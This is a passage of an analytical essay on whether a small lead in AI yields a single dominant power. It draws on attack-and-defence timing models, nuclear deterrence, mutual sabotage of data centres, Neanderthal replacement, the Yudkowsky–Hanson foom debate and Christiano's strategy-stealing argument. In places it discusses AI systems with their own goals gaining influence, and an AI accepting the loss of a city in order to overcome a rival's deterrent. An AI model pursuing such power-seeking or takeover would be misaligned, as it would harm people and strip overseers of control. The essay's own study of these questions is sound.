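2. The follower begins on day LT and finishes on day LT + TT. Its defence is ready on day LT + TT + DT.
3. The leader wins if its attack comes first, so if TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.
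4. TT is on both sides and cancels, which leaves AT < LT + DT.

The outcome is unipolar if that holds and multipolar otherwise. A follower that builds a defence exactly as fast as the leader builds an attack still loses, because the follower starts later.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the attack takes 100 days, the defence takes 50, and the follower takes off 51 days after the leader. The follower would be ready 101 days after the leader's takeoff, one day too late. If both systems had fewer resources, so that attack and defence each took 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days and the follower would be ready after 51 + 75 = 126 days, so it would survive with 24 days to spare.

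Slowing both sides' preparations equally helps the follower because the lag stays the same. If preparation times change by a factor *k*, the leader wins when *k*(AT − DT) < LT, where AT and DT are the original attack and defence preparation times and LT is the lag. In this example, a slowdown of just over 2 percent saves the follower. Speeding up both sides makes the same lag more dangerous. If AI made attack and defence preparations ten times faster, the leader would strike on day 10, but the follower would not be ready until day 56.

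If an attack took only weeks, the seven-month lag of Chinese AI systems would be far more than enough for a unipolar outcome, but the same attack might fail between rivals as close as the leading American companies. However, these are gaps between released products, and nobody has measured the gap the model depends on, which is between systems that can carry out a disabling attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest assigning probabilities instead. Someone who thinks the lag will probably be months and the attack and defence times only days might put at least 92 percent on a unipolar outcome. With an average lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and a defence time of 3 days, and only a few days' uncertainty about each, the chance is about 0.3 percent. The model is useful for showing which estimates would make a unipolar outcome likely, but not for judging whether those estimates are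 right.

They do think that defence could easily take longer than attack, and they base this on cybersecurity. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw at random in a system with 100 hidden flaws, there is a 99 percent chance that they find different ones and the attack works. If the defender finds and repairs 90 while the attacker finds 10, the attacker still has about a two in three chance of having found at least one that the defender missed. The defender is safe only after repairing nearly all of them. More investment makes this more feasible, so the advantage may pass to the defender as both sides spend more.

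### What the model assumes

Takeoff time cancels out only because it is the same for both systems. A follower that copied the leader's methods might get through takeoff faster. In the 100-day example, a follower that saved two days would survive. A more cautious developer might take longer, which would have the same effect as a longer lag.

The model also assumes that a system completes its defence once and that no attack can succeed afterwards. Real defences need renewing, and a leader that failed the first time could try again with a better method, so the model probably overstates the follower's safety. On the other hand, it assumes that a follower can't begin its defence until its own takeoff ends. Engineers could start repairing flaws years earlier, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that they do.

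A leader may also decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 40. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in three. If the rival can retaliate so badly that failure is worth −100, the chance has to be above 80 percent. And if failure costs nothing compared with doing nothing, any chance of success is good enough. The penalty for failure may therefore matter as much as the size of the lead. (The model rules out a bargain between the two sides, which would be another reason not to attack.)

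The follower can't count on saving itself by striking first, because the leader can strike sooner. The follower's attack is ready on day LT + TT + AT and the leader's defence on day TT + DT, so the attack succeeds if AT + LT < DT. With an attack time of 20 days, a defence time of 60 and a lag of 30, the follower could attack 50 days after the leader's takeoff, ten days before the leader's defence was ready, but the leader could have attacked 30 days earlier. Whenever the follower's attack would beat the leader's defence, the leader's would beat the follower's defence by a larger margin. In the 100-day example, the follower's attack would not be ready until day 151, far too late against a leader that needed only 50 days to defend itself.

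So the follower can win this way only if the leader holds back, as the United States did from 1945 to 1949. That makes restraint risky for the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack and the follower to defend, much as in the simple model. Their reason is that a failed attack would leave the leader about as well off as a successful defence, which seems doubtful if the rival has a nuclear arsenal.

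When neither side knows who is ahead, each has to worry that the other will attack first, so defence looks more attractive. Having more rivals also encourages caution, since a unipolar outcome requires the leader to defeat all of them. If it has an 80 percent chance against each of five rivals and the chances are independent, it beats all five only about a third of the time. If all five run the same vulnerable software, the chance could be close to 80 percent again. Rivals that differ from each other are therefore harder to eliminate together, even if each is no stronger.

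### Would nuclear weapons be a refuge?

The model's most serious gap for states is that it leaves out the armed forces a government has before it has advanced AI. A country whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack in effect already has a defence before the race begins, at least against conquest. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) attribute much of the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union to this threat of a second strike, and ask whether artificial general intelligence would end it.

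The leader might overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its hidden weapons. Missile submarines survive because nobody knows where they are, so a better way of tracking them would be like a predator small enough to enter its prey's burrow. The leader could also try to disable the systems that transmit the order to launch, or build better missile defences. It would have to do these things extremely well. If a country has 200 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them, ten remain. If the leader's defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, there is only about a 35 percent chance that they stop all ten. With a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, that rises to about 90 percent, which still leaves about one chance in ten of losing at least one city. A cautious government would be unlikely to accept that risk, but an AI system with nothing to lose in the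 city might.

Nuclear weapons also protect a country much better against invasion than against economic competition, because a government could not as credibly threaten nuclear war over another country's economic growth or the bankruptcy of its own companies. A country or bloc that could outgrow all others, as Davidson thinks one might, would have little need to attack. Companies have no arsenals, and depend on the law and their governments to stop rivals from sabotaging them.

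### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

If a second strike might stop working, a follower has a reason to act earlier. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposed that states rely on a threat of mutual sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to disrupt the project, perhaps first with covert cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents the threat as one part of a strategy that also includes keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands and investing in American chip manufacturing.

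Governments that are behind would have strong motives to intervene. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a country with a large enough lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development and build up a decisive economic and eventually military advantage. The leading country could also lose control of its own superintelligence, which might then disempower both sides. Neither outcome is acceptable to China, so an American promise to use the technology kindly would not remove China's reason to intervene.

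In the lag-attack-defence model, sabotage that delays the leader by *S* days changes the condition for a unipolar outcome to AT + *S* < LT + DT. In the 100-day example, two days of disruption would save the follower. With a seven-month lag, a 30-day attack and a 15-day defence, the follower would have to delay the leader by more than 195 days. The leader can also sabotage the follower. If each delays the other equally, the lag is unchanged, and the follower's only gain is more time for both sides to negotiate or prepare.

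*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to enforce limits on AI. It argues for mutual restraint, assurance and efforts to make societies more resilient. Its main concern is preventive war. That danger is real because sabotage has to come before the leader can use its advantage, whereas a nuclear second strike answers an attack that has plainly happened. A government considering sabotage must therefore decide from incomplete intelligence whether a rival's training run is a bid for dominance or an ordinary product. Acting too readily may start the war it hoped to avoid, but if it waits for proof, the leader may already be strong enough to ignore the threat.

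Sabotage also requires a target that rivals can find. Large data centres are easy to find, but a breakthrough in algorithms could spread across many small ones, and destroying a building does not destroy a model if copies exist elsewhere. The threat of sabotage is therefore most useful while progress still depends on huge concentrations of chips and rivals can locate them.

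## Replacement by a close relative, from Neanderthals to hybrid salamanders

People who think a small edge leads to total dominance often point to the replacement of Neanderthals by modern humans. The two were closely related enough to have children together, but only modern humans survive as a separate population. Archaeologists can't say how much of the replacement was due to violence and how much to competition for food and shelter, and it isn't certain that modern humans had an advantage.

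### How long the two overlapped

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. According to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024), modern humans reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago, so the two overlapped there for at least 5,000 years. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) puts the overlap at 10,000 to 15,000 years if one includes the Levant, the land bridge between Africa and Eurasia. At 25 years per generation, these estimates amount to 200 to 600 generations.

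The dates are uncertain because less than 1 percent of a bone's original radiocarbon is left after 40,000 years. If modern material supplied 1 percent of the carbon in a sample, a 40,000-year-old bone would look about 33,000 years old. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* reports that Neanderthals survived in southern Iberia until perhaps 36,000 years ago. But Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, cite newer work that attributes such late dates to contamination and dates the youngest Neanderthal sites to 41,000 or 42,000 years ago.

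### Models in which modern humans had an edge

In 1989 the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow calculated that a 2 percent difference in mortality could have eliminated the Neanderthals in about 30 generations, or a thousand years. But a constant advantage of 2 percent per generation would take about 460 generations to reduce the Neanderthals' share of the population from 99 to 1 percent. To do it in 30 generations, modern humans would have to gain about 36 percent on them every generation. A 2 percent difference in mortality can have that effect only if it applies every year of a person's life, or if competition magnifies it.

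In *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, Flores used the time Neanderthals took to die out to estimate how much lower modern human mortality was. In the model, both species share one food supply and have the same birth rate, but modern humans die slightly less often. If β is the Neanderthal death rate and *d* is the proportion by which the modern human rate is lower, the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans shrinks over time *t* as exp(−β*dt*). Using a lifespan of 30 to 40 years and an extinction time of 5,000 to 10,000 years, Flores estimated a mortality difference of only 0.3 to 0.8 percent.

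This figure is too low, because Flores took the extinction time to be 1/(β*d*), and by then the ratio has fallen only to 37 percent of its starting value. A fall from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent takes about nine times as long. To fit the same dates, the difference must therefore be roughly 3 to 7 percent, which is still modest.

*Living on the edge*, a 2019 study of Neanderthal demography, found that a drop of less than 1.5 percent in the survival of the youngest children would have led to extinction within 2,000 years. A drop of 0.4 percent would have taken 10,000 years. A species that breeds slowly can't replace many extra deaths. But a shrinking population usually has more food per head, which helps it recover, so the decline continues only if something offsets this, as a competitor would by taking the spare food.

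Competition with modern humans is at least a plausible cause of the Neanderthals' extinction. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, matched archaeological sites to simulations of past climates and concluded that the two species used similar niches. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* reports later simulations in which competition could explain such a rapid disappearance, but climate change and interbreeding could not.

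### A lead in culture that reinforces itself

Modern humans' edge may have been in what they had learned rather than in their biology. Neanderthal brains were about as large as ours (Stanford News, *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers*, 2016). Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, added culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations. In their model, a larger population can maintain more skills, and more skills let the population grow. A small group with a higher level of culture could exclude a larger one, even if individuals in both groups were equally intelligent. This was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed.

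Kumata, Kadowaki and Wakano (2026), in *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion*, analyse a related model in which the two species are identical in every respect. With the numbers from one of their simulations, it works like this:

1. A given area supports 20 people at a low level of culture and 50 at a high level.
2. A species reaches the high level once it has more than 13 skilled people in the area. Half of its people are skilled, so it needs more than 26 in total.
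3. Each person holds back the other species half as much as their own.
4. If both species have a low level of culture, they settle at about 13 people each, and neither reaches 26.
5. If modern humans already have 50 people in the area, their effect on the Neanderthals is equivalent to 25 extra Neanderthals. The land supports only 20 at their level of culture, so the Neanderthals die out.

The equations allow four stable outcomes:

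| Which species has the advanced culture | Neanderthals | Modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13 | 13 |
| Modern humans only | 0 | 50 |
| Neanderthals only | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 33 | 33 |

This is a priority effect, and it would have worked just as well in the Neanderthals' favour. The model doesn't explain why modern humans gained the advantage first, because the simulation starts with a dense, skilled population of them in one corner of the map. It also leaves out learning between the species. If the Neanderthals had picked up the new skills in time, both species could have survived at higher numbers than before.

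Even a self-reinforcing lead may fail to spread. In the simulations, a sparse population of modern humans arrives first and lives alongside the Neanderthals, then a dense, skilled population follows and replaces the Neanderthals. A narrow corridor of land never stops the sparse population, but it can stop the dense one at the exit, where people spread into open country and their density may fall below the level that sustains the advanced culture.

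Kolodny and Feldman doubt that a cultural lead caused the replacement. The two species' tools in the Levant were indistinguishable in the period before the replacement, and the burst of new tools and art in Europe may have resulted from the two species meeting. If so, the order of events in the cultural models is wrong.

### Models with no advantage at all

Kolodny and Feldman show that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being better at anything. In their model, whenever a band of hunter-gatherers in Europe dies out, a copy of a randomly chosen band of either species takes its place. In the main version, bands also occasionally migrate from Africa to Europe, but none go the other way. Modern humans can therefore vanish from Europe repeatedly and come back, but the Neanderthals have no population elsewhere that could return, so given enough time they are certain to disappear.

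If bands can migrate both ways, the larger population is still much more likely to win. If Africa had twice as many bands as Europe, and every band were equally likely to migrate, modern humans would win nearly four times as often as Neanderthals.

To test the model, Kolodny and Feldman ran 500 simulations for each population size and compared them with 12,000 years of coexistence. With 5,000 people in Europe living in bands of 50, they would reject pure chance only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. They argue that an advantage below about 0.01 percent would hardly matter in populations this small, though they don't claim that the species were equally fit. Where only a few hundred or a few thousand people were competing, even a 1 percent advantage might not have mattered much.

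*Genomic replacement of native Cobitis lutheri with introduced C. tetralineata* describes a similar case in fish, in which one kind of loach replaced the gene pool of another after people connected two river systems. The newcomers interbred with the natives, and few pure natives arrived from other streams to restore the native gene pool. If the newcomers had kept coming, their genes would eventually have replaced the native ones even without any advantage.

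In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 without modern humans present. They ran each setting ten times, for up to 10,000 years, with birth and death rates based on those of modern humans. Inbreeding alone threatened only the populations of 50. An Allee effect, in which people have fewer children because mates are scarce, was much more dangerous. In a population of 1,000, it caused extinction in all ten runs if it was strong enough to lengthen the average gap between births from three years to four.

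Recent hunter-gatherers have average gaps of 2.3 to 5.4 years between births, which Vaesen and colleagues take as a sign that the effect is realistic. But the model might equally be too pessimistic, since groups with gaps of more than four years have survived. Timing is also a problem for the model, because Neanderthals had lived in small populations for over 300,000 years but disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans may have contributed by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them from each other.

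### Why the outcome cannot tell the models apart

All of these models end with the Neanderthals extinct, so the extinction itself is not evidence for one model over another. Most also include numbers that nobody can measure well, such as how long a band lasted, and modellers can adjust these to fit the dates. The route and speed of the replacement are more useful for telling the models apart.

Shultz and colleagues simulated 100 bands in a line, with Neanderthals on one half and modern humans on the other. When a band at the border died, one of its two neighbours took its place. With even odds in these contests, each species took over the whole line in about half of the simulations. When modern humans won 52 percent of the contests and Neanderthals 48, a relative edge of about 8 percent, modern humans took over the line about 98 percent of the time.

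The replacement also went faster when modern humans won 55 percent of the contests, taking 50,000 steps instead of the about 250,000 it took with even odds. Fitting 250,000 steps into 10,000 years would require each band to last only four years on average, and Shultz and colleagues conclude that chance is too slow to explain the replacement of Neanderthals.

That conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the map. In Kolodny and Feldman's model of a single line of bands, each territory changes hands about 2,500 times before chance produces a winner. In their geographic version, where 100 bands live along a chain of ten places, the median is 28. Over 10,000 years, a territory would change hands about once every four years in the first model and once every 360 years in the second. Europe matched neither layout, so neither figure settles the question.

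Shultz and colleagues have a better argument, based on how the border moved. If chance alone had moved it, it would have gone back and forth, and Neanderthals would probably have spent long periods in Africa, but nobody has found their bones or tools there. Modern humans also replaced two other groups, the Denisovans of Asia and archaic Africans. If each case were a coin toss, modern humans would win all three only one time in eight.

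One-way migration would make the same side win every time, though, so the three replacements are evidence only against the idea that each side was equally likely to win. Shultz and colleagues reply that one-way migration is itself a sign of an advantage, because it is hard to see why else one species could move into the other's territory but not the reverse. That seems right unless geography or population size explains the difference. Some advantage is probably the best explanation, but the outcome doesn't show how large it was.

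### What ancient DNA adds

Modern humans and Neanderthals had met long before the final replacement. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* dates one episode of interbreeding to about 200,000 years ago. *Hypothesis*, a 2026 article on Neanderthal origins, puts the modern human contribution at about 5 percent of Neanderthal ancestry. The modern human line also seems to be the source of Neanderthals' Y chromosomes and their mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. These early contacts replaced parts of the Neanderthal genome, but the Neanderthals lasted another 150,000 years or more. Whatever advantage modern humans had later either didn't exist yet or wasn't enough to displace them.

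Neanderthals and modern humans interbred again between about 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. Sümer and colleagues trace the Neanderthal DNA shared by all people outside Africa to this episode, and it makes up 2 to 3 percent of their ancestry today. Some early modern humans in Europe and Siberia had additional Neanderthal ancestors but left few or no descendants in later populations.

Modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, but individual groups of modern humans could still die out. Sümer and colleagues found that people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia belonged to a single population of around 300, with no known descendants. A small founding group, like a rare mutant, can disappear whatever its advantages.

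*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports DNA from 27 late Neanderthals in Belgium and France. With earlier work, researchers now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none shows recent modern human ancestry. By contrast, all 13 modern human genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of the 13 people had Neanderthal ancestors only four to ten generations back.

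This one-sided pattern fits poorly with models in which Neanderthals gradually merged into the modern human population. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, for example, models small groups of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities. We would then expect at least some late Neanderthals to have mixed ancestry. However, sixteen people are a small sample, and children with parents from both groups may mostly have grown up among modern humans.

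Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also found no build-up of harmful mutations over time, and no sign of recent close inbreeding in their best-preserved genome. These findings are evidence against genetic decline as the main cause of the extinction, but weaker evidence against the Allee effect in Vaesen's model, which would leave fewer traces in DNA.

After the two species mixed, natural selection acted on each piece of Neanderthal DNA separately. Neanderthal populations had been small, so slightly harmful mutations had often become common by chance, and selection removed many of these from the larger modern human population. In 2024 Leonardo Iasi and colleagues compared more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes and found that most of this selection happened within about 100 generations. Some long stretches of the genome lost nearly all their Neanderthal DNA, while a few Neanderthal variants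 that affect skin, immunity or metabolism became common.

Other Neanderthal variants outlasted the Neanderthal population but survive only at low frequencies. *Muscle AMP deaminase activity was lower in Neandertals than in modern humans* reports that a Neanderthal variant of the gene for a muscle enzyme has a frequency of 2 to 8 percent in Europeans. A Neanderthal variant of another gene reaches 6.9 percent in South Asia, according to *Regulation of NAT1 activity in modern humans by a novel phosphorylation site*.

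### Salamanders and honeybees that took over only in part

Introgression is the movement of genes from one species into another through repeated interbreeding. Interbreeding combines genes from different lineages, which Lenski's bacteria could not do. A first-generation hybrid gets half its DNA from the invader, and each further generation of mating with natives halves that share, to less than 2 percent after five such generations. A variant that helps its carriers can keep spreading while the rest of the invader's DNA disappears.

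Replacement can be uneven, as it was among California's salamanders. In the mid-20th century, bait dealers brought in barred tiger salamanders, which interbred with the native California tiger salamander. In 2010, Benjamin Fitzpatrick and colleagues reported that three of 68 introduced gene variants had spread some 90 kilometres into the native range within about 60 years and largely replaced the native versions there. The other 65 had barely moved beyond the region where people had released the salamanders. Simulations showed that chance alone was unlikely to produce this pattern, so selection had probably favoured the three.

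The takeover was quick where it happened. *Rapid fixation of non-native alleles revealed by genome-wide SNP analysis* (Fitzpatrick, Johnson and colleagues, 2009), an earlier study of five wild hybrid populations, found that some introduced gene variants had already fully replaced the native ones. According to the paper on loaches, this took only about 20 generations.

A distant pond with just those three variants is still about 96 percent native by this count. Whether the invader has won there depends on whether one counts genes, individuals or species. Similarly, an AI technique can spread to every developer without its inventor gaining control of any of them.

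African honeybees came closer to a complete takeover. In 1957 some escaped from experimental colonies in Brazil, where beekeepers already kept European honeybees. The escaped bees interbred with the European bees and outcompeted them, and the hybrids spread across much of the Americas in less than 50 years, according to *Selection and hybridization shaped the rapid spread of African honey bee ancestry* (Calfee, Agra and colleagues, 2020). The hybrids now live from northern Argentina to northern California.

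The African bees' advance stalled in cooler climates. *The Genomic Basis of Adaptation to High Elevations in Africanized Honey Bees* reports that African ancestry is consistently above 80 percent in the lowland tropics and falls towards zero in colder regions, over hundreds of kilometres. This happened in both North and South America, which suggests that the bees' advantage became a disadvantage in the cold, rather than that they ran out of time to spread. The number of resident European bees also mattered. *Dominance of African racial ancestry in honey bee colonies of Mexico* cites studies in Brazil, Costa Rica and Mexico that found fewer African genetic markers where beekeepers had previously kept many European colonies.

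European honeybees did not disappear from the whole of the Americas, because the advantage the hybrids had in one environment did not hold everywhere. Someone who had watched the hybrids cross Brazil and then Central America might have predicted otherwise by assuming that it would.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Some people in the AI debate draw a larger conclusion from human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, makes a version of this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure. Evolution had only a few million years to produce the differences. Yet humans have built cities and visited the Moon, while chimpanzees depend on us for their survival. Yudkowsky infers that fairly small gains in intelligence can bring vast power,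 so an AI somewhat smarter than us might be far more powerful.

Paul Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution wasn't selecting for what made humans powerful. Chimpanzees' ancestors didn't succeed or fail by their ability to do science or build up technology over generations, so evolution left easy improvements in these abilities unused. Once these abilities began to matter for survival, our ancestors could improve quickly. But AI developers are trying to make every model useful, so they should find most of the easy improvements along the way, and a slightly less powerful AI should appear before a very powerful one.

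The Neanderthal case gives Yudkowsky some support, because Neanderthals were much more like us than chimpanzees are and were still completely replaced. But if modern humans replaced them because of a lead in culture, we can infer little about the gap in power from the biological gap. In the model by Kumata and colleagues, there is no biological gap between the two species, and one still ends up with 50 people in an area where the other has none.

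Our own history also suggests that brains alone did not make us dominant. Modern humans had existed for well over 100,000 years before they replaced the Neanderthals, and the Neanderthals had survived earlier contact with them. Farming, cities and industry came within roughly the last 12,000 years, without any comparable change in the human brain. Most of our power over chimpanzees therefore comes from knowledge that people built up over many generations. This fits Christiano's account, though Yudkowsky could answer that a small change in the brain made it possible to build up knowledge.

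Christiano's reply is weaker if power depends on a threshold. In the cultural model, a species can keep growing if it has slightly more than 26 people in an area, but falls back if it has slightly fewer. AI might have a similar threshold at Bostrom's crossover point, where it drives most of its own improvement. A steady rise in ability could then produce a sudden rise in power, even if developers had been improving that ability all along. Unlike evolution, developers might anticipate such a threshold, because they now measure how well their systems do research, but they could still miss one that depends on an ability nobody tests.

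A threshold would not by itself produce a single winner. In the cultural model, both species survive if both reach the high level before either has driven the other out. For AI, the outcome would again depend on how far the followers lag behind and how long attack and defence take. We can't infer any of these from the gap between human and chimpanzee brains.

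## What AI rivals can do that species cannot

AI developers can plan, copy each other's abilities, redesign their products and make deals. Advanced AI systems probably could plan too. Rats can't plan to take over an island, and the birds that live there can't form an alliance before the rats arrive. Some of these differences make a single winner more likely than the biology suggests, and others less likely.

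### Seeing dominance coming

A species with a small edge spreads only if the edge helps it immediately, but an actor that plans can accept losses now for a better position later. Suppose an AI platform becomes more useful as more of a user's colleagues adopt it, and a new platform is 50 percent better than the old one. If a share *x* of people use the new platform, joining it is worth 1.5*x* and staying with the old one is worth 1 − *x*, so joining is better only if *x* is above 40 percent. An invader that started at 1 percent would vanish, but a company could give the new platform away until enough people used it. The established company could cut its own prices in response, so the advantage goes to whichever company can afford to lose money for longer, usually the leader.

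A leader can also keep its discoveries secret, buy promising rivals or lobby for rules that only it can meet. But its rivals may anticipate this and combine against it while they are still strong enough to stop it.

Weaker powers may not combine against a leader, so a balance of power can be stable even when one has a modest lead. Suppose three powers have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and a group can eliminate the others if it has more than half of the remaining strength. The two weaker powers could eliminate the leader, by 7 to 5, but the power with 4 could then eliminate the power with 3, so the weakest has a good reason to refuse. The weaker partner in any other pair would face the same risk, so all three survive. Equal strength doesn't always make a balance safe. If each power had a strength of 4, two of them could safely eliminate the third, because neither could then eliminate the other.

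This example assumes that strengths stay fixed and promises are worthless. If the leader is growing quickly, the others have to act before it passes half of the total strength, whether or not they trust each other. Foresight probably helps several powers survive if the leader's rise is slow and visible, and helps the leader if its rise is fast or hidden.

### Do innovations leak out?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. "Foom" is their word for an AI rapidly improving itself. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours and to leave one AI far smarter than anything else, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions. Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that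 a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 10 percent.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which showed the public hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse in 1968. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

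Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's team failed to pull ahead because it produced so little of the progress it used. If a group creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent better at research speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent. If it creates 30 percent, the gain is 15 percent. An AI that did its own research, rewrote its own code and eventually built its own hardware would gain nearly the full 50 percent. Hanson called such visions "dreams of autarky", or self-sufficiency. He argued that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but that small groups that trade with everyone else remain far more capable.

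A simple equation shows what they disagree about. Let *D* be the leader's lead, measured in ideas that its rivals don't have:

d*D*/d*t* = *a* + (*b* − *c*)*D*

Here *a* is the number of extra ideas the leader would find each year regardless of its lead, *b* is how much each idea in its lead adds to its research, and *c* is the rate at which its secrets leak. If *a* = 20, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.5, the lead stops growing at 100 ideas, where leaks cancel out new discoveries. If *b* rises to 0.6, the lead grows by more than 10 percent a year without limit. Hanson in effect expects *c* to be larger than *b*, and Yudkowsky expects the opposite for advanced AI.

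The evidence so far looks better for Hanson on this point. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to have so little in common that they would find it hard to trade improvements. In fact the leading companies use broadly similar designs, and their followers have stayed within months of them, partly by copying. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most innovation consists of many small steps, which fits the small margins by which first place has changed hands. (He also thought that AI was at least a century away, which now looks much too slow.)

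The balance could still change if a leader stopped selling its best models, which would lower *c*, or if AI did more of the research, which would raise *b*. It could also change if research became much faster. Yudkowsky describes simulated researchers that run at ten thousand times human speed. At that speed, a rival fifty minutes behind would be about a year behind in research time. Secrets that leak when employees change jobs or publish papers would spread far too slowly to help that rival, though AI spies might be faster.

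Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology:

- On smooth ground, nobody takes over even if the competitors share nothing.
- On steeper ground, one competitor wins if they keep their discoveries to themselves, but not if they share.
- On ground with cliffs, a single discovery lets one competitor take over even if they have shared everything up to then.

He thought a small lead would probably bring a larger advantage in molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, and that in AI it could bring a sudden, very large one. When a small lead matters that much, people's beliefs affect the outcome, because developers who expect a single winner will stop sharing and so help to produce one. Hanson warned about this and compared it to a total war that happens because enough people believe in it. This can't happen among competing species, because they don't form expectations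 about who will win.

### Redesign without waiting for mutations

In one of Lenski's flasks, the leading bacteria lost partly because an early mutation kept them from benefiting from a better one later. An AI company in the same position could drop the method that was holding it back and adopt its rival's. This makes early mistakes less damaging, and it helps followers more than leaders, because followers can see which designs have worked.

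Yudkowsky stressed a different effect of redesign, which favours whoever is first. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. Natural selection has produced new species with few changes to how selection itself works, sex being one of them, and science has improved human knowledge without changing the brain much. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to achieve little below some level of ability and to accelerate above it, much as research does when its elasticity passes 1.

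Hanson replied that this theory didn't fit history well. It seemed to imply that growth sped up far more with the first humans than with farming or industry, whereas the three increases look similar in size. The objection is fair, although estimates of growth two million years ago can't be very precise. Even if Yudkowsky is right about acceleration, several projects could reach the critical level at about the same time.

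### How past growth transitions shared their gains

Hanson's broader evidence comes from the few times when growth sped up dramatically. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* says the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, each much less time than the previous economy had taken to double. In his 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson predicts that the next switch would take a few years at most and lead to an economy that doubles every week to a month.

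Early adopters gained from each transition, but Hanson thinks they gained less each time. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, whereas farming and industry left far more room for latecomers. He suggests three reasons:

1. Fewer generations now pass in the time the economy takes to double. If others need some fixed fraction of a doubling time to catch up, the first movers have fewer generations in which to displace them.
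2. People share information better. If lineages can't learn from each other, a useful new trait can spread only by its holders replacing everyone else.
3. Economies depend on each other more. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much on the rest of Western Europe, with which it was closely connected.

As Hanson notes, Western Europe as a whole gained substantially relative to outsiders, and European countries later colonised much of the world. So the example is reassuring for the leader's close partners but worrying for everyone else. The trend is also based on about four transitions, with no measure of how unequal each was.

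Hanson's growth forecast makes the first reason especially important. If the economy doubled every month, a rival seven months behind would be smaller by a factor of 128. If it doubled every week, the factor would be about a billion. Gains would be fairly even only if copying sped up along with growth, shortening the lag.

Some commenters on the post doubted that AI would follow the pattern of earlier transitions. Farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, they argued, while an AI company can keep its code on its own servers. They also said that AI would replace human brains, whereas people displaced by machines in the past could find other work. Companies keep their code on their own servers today, but rivals have still learned a lot from their models' outputs.

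### If anyone can copy a winning strategy

A rival can copy plans as well as technology. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers a world where AIs with goals of their own control 1 percent of resources and people control 99 percent. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence, a group of people of similar size could use an equivalent one. He means flexible influence, such as money, which its owner can decide how to use later.

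The argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, is based on symmetry. If people are divided into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI, and every group can do whatever the AI does, then each of the 100 competitors should expect the same share of the future. People should therefore end up with 99 percent of it. In the growth equation, copying reduces everyone's *s* to zero, so shares stay where they started.

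Christiano doesn't think the assumption is really true. He calls it a good enough approximation to start from, and lists eleven ways it could fail:

| Problem | Why people may be unable to match the strategy | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | They may not know how to build a powerful AI that does what they want | The most important failure |
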